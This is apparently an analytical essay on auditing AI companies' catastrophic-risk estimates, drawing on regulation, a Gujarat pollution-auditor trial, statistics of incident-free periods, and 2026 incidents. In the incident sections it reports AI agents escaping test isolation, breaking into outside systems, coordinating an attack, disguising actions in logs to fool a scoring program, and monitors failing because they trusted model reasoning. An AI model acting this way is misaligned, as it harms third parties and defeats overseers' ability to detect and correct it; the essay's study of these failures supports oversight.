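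The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. These evaluators test the model but don't have to check whether the company multiplied its probabilities correctly or reported its staff's views accurately.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version the legislature passed would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, forcing courts to decide how much risk is too much. Amendments replaced most of that bill with rules modelled on California's, including the ban on misleading statements.

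No federal statute requires a developer to estimate catastrophic risk. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works as a licensing system in practice. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that pledge alone doesn't commit them to publish the auditors' views of their risk estimates.

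GovAI points out that lawmakers in California, New York and Europe based their laws partly on frameworks that companies had already written. This made the laws easier to comply with, but it also means that a company with a vague framework has made fewer specific commitments that it could violate.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A regulator can change how auditors are chosen and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether this makes auditors more honest. Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's environmental regulator. Because the factory chose and paid the auditor, an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

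The researchers worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the team assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the factories, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% actually did. Many of their false readings were just below the limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories then reduced their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

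Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so incompetence can't explain their false readings under the old one. But the trial combined several changes, so it can't show how much each contributed.

AI evaluation has some of the same problems. Anthropic chooses its reviewers, although the Trust must approve them. METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 for free, so central payment would have removed little pressure. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access. A government or industry body could control that access, and could assign reviewers at random if there were enough qualified ones.

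Back-checks work less well for estimates of AI risk. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same chimney's emissions again to find out whether the auditor had lied, but nobody can directly measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. A second team could still check parts of the estimate, such as whether the company counted its survey answers correctly or whether its monitors catch planted sabotage.

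### An audit, step by step

An audit of a developer's risk estimate could combine these reviews with a confidential staff poll. The question should be set before anyone sees the answer, because people who have seen it may adjust the question. The poll should come before staff read the auditor's findings, which they might otherwise repeat.

1. Fix the question. The company and the auditor agree on the harm, the models, the period and the safeguards before collecting any estimates. Anthropic's policy already settles which models a report covers, but not the period.

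2. Rebuild the arithmetic. The auditor turns the argument into a formula, gives each verbal rating a range, and checks whether several claims could fail together. If a model has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 50 chance of attempting serious sabotage, and the safeguards miss between 5% and 50% of attempts, the result runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100. The panel that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study did similar work. METR has gone through Anthropic's arguments claim by claim, but its published reviews grade the claims in words.

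3. Poll the technical staff in confidence. An outside body runs the poll and holds the individual answers. Anthropic's survey of 16 people is the closest precedent, although the company knew who had given which answer.

4. Compare the spread with the published rating. Suppose the company defines "low" as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and 30% of its staff answer above 1 in 1,000. It should then either change the rating or explain why it disagrees with them. This step appears to be untried at any large developer, and it is impossible until a company defines its words.

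5. Test the claims that carry the rating. For Anthropic, these include the claim that its models can't hide dangerous abilities. The auditor could plant sabotage in ordinary work and count how often the monitors notice. If they caught all 59 of 59 planted acts, we could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of acts like those, though a clever model might choose a different kind. Anthropic has run related tests by deliberately training misaligned models and asking auditors to find the problem. METR thought those problems were too obvious for the tests to provide much reassurance about subtler ones. It later suggested keeping some tests in reserve, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

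6. Publish dissent. The auditor publishes its disagreements and the distribution of staff answers, along with its opinion of the report before the company revised it. METR has published both its disagreements and its reviews of the original reports. The staff's answers would be new.

7. Record forecasts for later scoring. Staff and auditors predict test scores and other results that will be known by the next report. METR recommended more predictions about model performance in October 2025, and in March it was still complaining that Anthropic made too few that could turn out to be wrong.

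### Secrecy, cost and competence

Secrecy already limits what readers can learn from reviews. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern if faster progress is dangerous. METR could still state its overall conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

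The proposed poll largely avoids this problem, because a chart showing that 12% of staff put a risk above 1 in 100 contains no information about how to train a model. A company might still want to hide the chart because it is embarrassing or could be used in court, and an auditor should require the company to give that reason instead of citing trade secrets.

The poll would be cheap for a large developer. If 200 people each spent three hours on it, at $1,000 an hour, it would cost $600,000. For the full audit, time is a bigger obstacle than money. METR's first review took about ten weeks. Its November review assessed Anthropic's models as they stood 113 days before it was published, and the company had released newer ones by then. An auditor with permanent access could do much of the work before a release, but might come to share the staff's assumptions. Smaller developers would need a simpler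 version, perhaps covering only the threats their models could plausibly pose.

Auditors may also lack the necessary knowledge. METR acknowledged in May that it didn't have the expertise to judge whether AI research would give early warning of automation in biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and its policy allows it to divide a report among several reviewers. Each reviewer might then approve one risk as "low" without anyone checking whether the combined risk is still low. At least one reviewer therefore needs to see the whole estimate, even without being an expert on every part.

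Nobody yet knows how often AI auditors are right about catastrophic risk. Giving the same evidence to two teams that don't confer would at least show how much the verdict depends on who does the audit. If one team concluded "very low" and the other "medium", the company would have no good reason to publish only one rating.

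## What incidents, and their absence, say about an estimate

Much of a catastrophe estimate cannot be audited, so reviewers also look at what has happened so far. METR, for example, counted the uneventful public use of Opus 4.6 in favour of Anthropic's ratings. A period without incidents is more reassuring if there were many chances for something to go wrong and if someone would have noticed when it did.

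### Quiet periods

If each trial has an independent chance $p$ of failure, the chance of $n$ trials in a row without one is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians often ask how large $p$ could be before such a run would have less than a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 1 in 100. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such trials. The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger ruled out only risks above roughly 1 in 8 per flight.

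If an AI company counts each session as a trial, the bound it gets is a risk per session, and its models may handle millions of sessions a day. At a million sessions a day, a risk of 1 in 100,000 per session would mean an average of ten disasters a day. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000 per year, the company would need about a trillion sessions without a disaster, which would take 3,000 years. Counting days or years as trials gives the same 3,000 years, because dividing the same experience into smaller pieces adds no evidence about the yearly risk.

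The trials also have to be comparable. A model that can't carry out a long cyberattack will never do so, however many sessions it runs. If only 1 in 100 of those 300,000 clean sessions involved a model with both the ability and the access to do serious harm, the company has 3,000 relevant trials, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. The count falls back towards zero when the company releases a much more capable model. Some of the old record still applies, because the two models share training methods and safeguards, but nobody knows how much.

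Finally, the bound depends on whether monitors detect failures. If they detect only one in ten, the bound is ten times looser. According to METR, two outside researchers finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring system in October 2026 and reported several new vulnerabilities. METR had found others in Anthropic's system in March.

### How far one incident should move an estimate

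An incident can do more than change a failure rate. It can show that the argument behind an estimate is wrong. Suppose someone has a 1% doubt about a safety argument, and then something happens that is 20 times as likely if the argument is false as if it is sound. By Bayes' rule, the doubt becomes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 20}{0.01 \times 20 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 0.17$$

or about 17%. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 when the argument is sound and 1 in 50 when it isn't, the total risk rises from about 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 290. Most people would still think the argument is probably sound, and they should nevertheless raise their estimate of the risk more than elevenfold.

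The factor of 20 needs to be justified. It would be right if such an incident had a 40% chance of happening in the period if the argument were false, and a 2% chance if it were sound. An incident that the argument already allowed for, such as a model cheating on a coding test, might be nearly as likely in either case, so it should hardly change anyone's mind.

Two independent incidents of this strength would multiply the odds by 20 twice, raising the doubt from 1% to 80%. If the two share a cause, the second might add little evidence.

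The reason for a model's behaviour may also be more informative than the behaviour itself. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't establish misalignment, and that researchers who have investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. If such behaviour would occur fairly often even when the argument is sound, the likelihood ratio could be 3 instead of 20, and a 1% doubt about the argument would rise only to about 3%. Investigating the behaviour helps determine which ratio is right.

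### Three failures in 2026

The companies' own accounts of three failures in 2026 describe something that staff had assumed and that turned out to be false.

| | Assumption that failed | How it came to light | Place in the threat model | Rating change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Agents under test couldn't reach the internet or each other | The victim disclosed an attack, and OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later | Cyberattacks yes, escape from a test only partly | OpenAI publishes no overall rating |
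| Claude models break into outside systems | Tests had no internet access | A search that OpenAI's disclosure prompted | Misalignment yes, this route no | Misalignment: "very low" to "low" |
| Contractor traffic runs without filters | Filters covered the traffic that mattered | Anthropic disclosed it in August | Biological weapons yes, contractor platforms no | February rating: "very low" to "low", after the fact |

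The first incident began as a test of hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. The agents mostly wanted to learn how to fool the program that scored their tasks. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the effort did not improve their scores.

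OpenAI had earlier warnings. The agents first messaged each other on May 12, and later that month an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Staff fixed the immediate problem and restarted the tests. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had made the incident public.

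The agents shared discoveries and divided the work, so counting these runs as 1,200 independent trials would have been a serious error. The records were also not fully reliable, because agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The disguised actions were small experiments aimed at the scoring program, but a human investigator would read the same records. If the system being tested can alter the log, a log that shows no incident is weaker evidence that none occurred.

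OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", delayed some training and tightened its safeguards. In its April 2025 framework, it had treated models that undermine safeguards as a subject for further research. OpenAI has not published a probability of catastrophe, so outsiders cannot tell how much the incident changed its estimate.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she had got wrong before the incident, including the scale of the attack and the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure describes progress toward a takeover rather than its probability. Someone could accept it and still think the remaining steps very unlikely, for instance because companies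 will now isolate their tests properly.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In three incidents, spanning six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left a connection open.

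On July 22, those 141,006 runs would have looked like clean trials, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 1 in 47,000 per run. The true rate was about 1 in 23,500, twice that bound. The arithmetic would have been correct, but the runs looked clean because nobody had searched them for this problem.

In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. This is much better evidence than the earlier lack of reports, although it depends on how reliably Claude recognises such cases.

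Rep. Casar's office argued in a congressional letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the August Risk Report, which relies on monitoring to reveal a model that has gone badly wrong. In Anthropic's defence, the tests ran on separate infrastructure, and much of its argument concerns models working inside the company. The incidents are therefore strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic would notice anything serious anywhere, but weaker evidence against the claim that it would notice sabotage of its own research.

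Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since the models had repeatedly described the internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It admitted it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. When it tested newer monitors on the worst transcript, those that read the model's reasoning missed the problem because they also accepted the reasoning.

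The four incidents all happened in the same partner's tests, so they are closer to one failure of Anthropic's control over its testing than to four. They count for more as evidence about the models, because four different models behaved badly when they had the opportunity. But Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents therefore weaken its claim that known misalignment does little harm more than its claim that the models lack strong covert abilities.

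Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" on August 14, after the July account but before the harsher one in September. The change "was genuinely contested inside the company", according to Claude's review of the report, which The Next Web quotes. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that Anthropic had also not yet examined a separate incident. In that incident, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access during its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions. The "low" rating therefore reflected only part of what Anthropic knew a month later.

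### A rating revised backwards

The third failure was in Anthropic's safeguards, not in a model's behaviour. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological-weapons content didn't run on traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review.

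Anthropic later had a model search the traffic. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the search was perfect, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of misuse of about 1 in 17,000 people. At that rate, there would still be about three cases among the next 50,000. If Anthropic knows how many dangerous conversations its testers held, it can check the search by counting how many of them were flagged. A search that caught 80% would have had a 1 in 5 chance of missing a single real case.

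Anthropic's February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". This omission explains why the risk estimate was retroactively raised from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) places the change in the category for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, not novel ones.

Revising an old rating is good practice if the original stays available. The February rating was about a fixed set of models and safeguards, and Anthropic had learned that one of the safeguards was partly missing. The revision also provides some data on the chance that a company's safety argument contains a serious mistake, which is otherwise a guess. Anthropic rated four threats in February and corrected one of those ratings within six months. Four ratings are far too few to establish a rate, but the correction makes a figure like 1% hard to defend.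 Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely.

### Who investigates

The presidential commission on Challenger could question NASA's engineers. NASA set up the board that investigated Columbia, but rewrote its charter after critics questioned the board's independence. Aviation has permanent investigators, which in the United States work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is separate from the regulator, the FAA, so it can criticise both the FAA and the manufacturer. The manufacturer supplies experts, but the NTSB leads the investigation and can demand documents. The NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents, and victims' lawyers can't use its final report as evidence in a suit for damages.

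These investigators can also examine the estimate that proved wrong. In September 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB issued recommendations about the assumptions in Boeing's safety assessment, including how quickly pilots would respond when several alarms sounded at once.

OpenAI set the terms for the outside investigation of its agents. Wijk and colleagues had six days on its premises, up from a planned two, and OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. The investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators wrote that they had noted every redaction important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

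They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in next time, and that this concern had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Air accident investigators don't need an invitation, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in Fortune (2026) that people would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash inquiry in this way.

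In September, Anthropic agreed to broader terms that would give METR at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. METR also wants access to training data and the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An AI incident leaves no physical evidence to examine. Investigators can rerun a model from the middle of an incident to see what it usually does, but only if the company gives them access to the model.

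METR collected 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. Such a list is useful for finding causes, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, and the companies have that number.

Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack before a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A committee can compel testimony, but it has no permanent technical staff to compare incidents over time.

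### What companies must report

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers loss of control of a model, or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the model), if someone is hurt as a result. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

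Most of the 2026 failures would be hard to fit into this definition. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic's contractor problem involved no deception by a model. OpenAI's case is closer because its agents tried to disguise what they had done, but a lawyer could argue about whether they were deceiving OpenAI or a scoring program. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies this gap in American policy: serious incidents in testing may pose no imminent catastrophic risk.

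The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the code of practice, the first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day rule is the most relevant to the 2026 break-ins. It is less clear how the duty applies to a research model that a company never puts on the market. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from January 2027.

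These laws mostly concern harm that has already happened, whereas aviation also collects reports of near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and controllers, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. AI developers have no industry-wide equivalent.

### Near misses that look like successes

People often learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had students, NASA staff and contractors judge a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on an uncrewed spacecraft because time was short. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be well placed relative to the sun. In a third, it was badly placed and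 failed. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, but participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure.

In another experiment, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, even though everyone was told the same odds of damage. Earlier survival can be a good reason to lower a risk estimate, but here it added nothing because participants already knew the odds.

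Anthropic's July account gives a possible example, in which the company's most recent model stopped attacking once it identified its target as real. Anthropic cited this among its reasons for "cautious optimism", though it warned against concluding much from three cases. For the September assessment, researchers reran the model from points within the same incident, and it usually continued the attack. Anthropic then said the model's original stopping may have been "a lucky outcome".

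How people describe a near miss affects what they do next. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people took fewer precautions against a hazard after an event they saw as a disaster avoided, but not after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. The contractor problem could fairly be described as "staff found no misuse in 133 million exchanges" or as "for eleven months nothing would have stopped a misuser", and readers would probably worry more after the second description.

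Nuclear regulators score near misses numerically. In 1979, following a recommendation by Lewis and colleagues, the NRC began to analyse precursors, incidents that complete part of the path to a catastrophe without causing one. Analysts estimate how likely each incident was to lead to reactor core damage, given what had already gone wrong. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. A company that had ten separate incidents in a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, would have run a risk of about 1 in 100 even though no catastrophe occurred. For AI the probabilities would be guesses, but an auditor could compare the total with the company's published rating.

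### Hindsight, and writing estimates down first

The opposite mistake is to think, after an incident, that it was obvious all along. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Those who had been told that a particular outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than those who hadn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also collected predictions before President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, and found that people later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

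Knowing the outcome affects how harshly people judge a decision. In Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), 24% of one group said a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Another group considered much the same evidence after learning that a flood had occurred, and 57% found the city negligent for not having paid.

OpenAI's missed warnings in May may well have been as damning as they now look, but to judge how bad the mistake was, an investigator would need to know how many other odd events OpenAI's staff noticed that month and how many of those came to nothing. Cotra's list of surprises offers some protection against hindsight bias because it records what she hadn't expected, but she wrote it from memory after the investigation.

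A better protection is for staff to write down, before the period begins, how probable each kind of incident is if the safety argument is sound and how probable it is if the argument is unsound. Suppose they give 3% and 45% for a serious break-in that goes unnoticed for more than a month, and start with a 10% probability that the argument is unsound. If such a break-in happens, that probability should rise to about 63%. If they search properly and find that none has happened, it should fall to about 6%. Managers then can't decide afterwards that the incident was always compatible with their argument, and critics can't claim that it was inevitable. A half-year without incidents also raises confidence in the argument only modestly.

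The list would need an entry for serious incidents of unlisted kinds, because each of the three failures in 2026 happened in a way that the company's threat model had missed or only partly covered. The company could also decide in advance which results would raise its rating, and by how much. Some predictions could cover follow-up experiments, which produce results within weeks. In July, for instance, Anthropic's staff could have written down their predictions of how often the model that stopped its attack would stop again, then compared them with the reruns in September.
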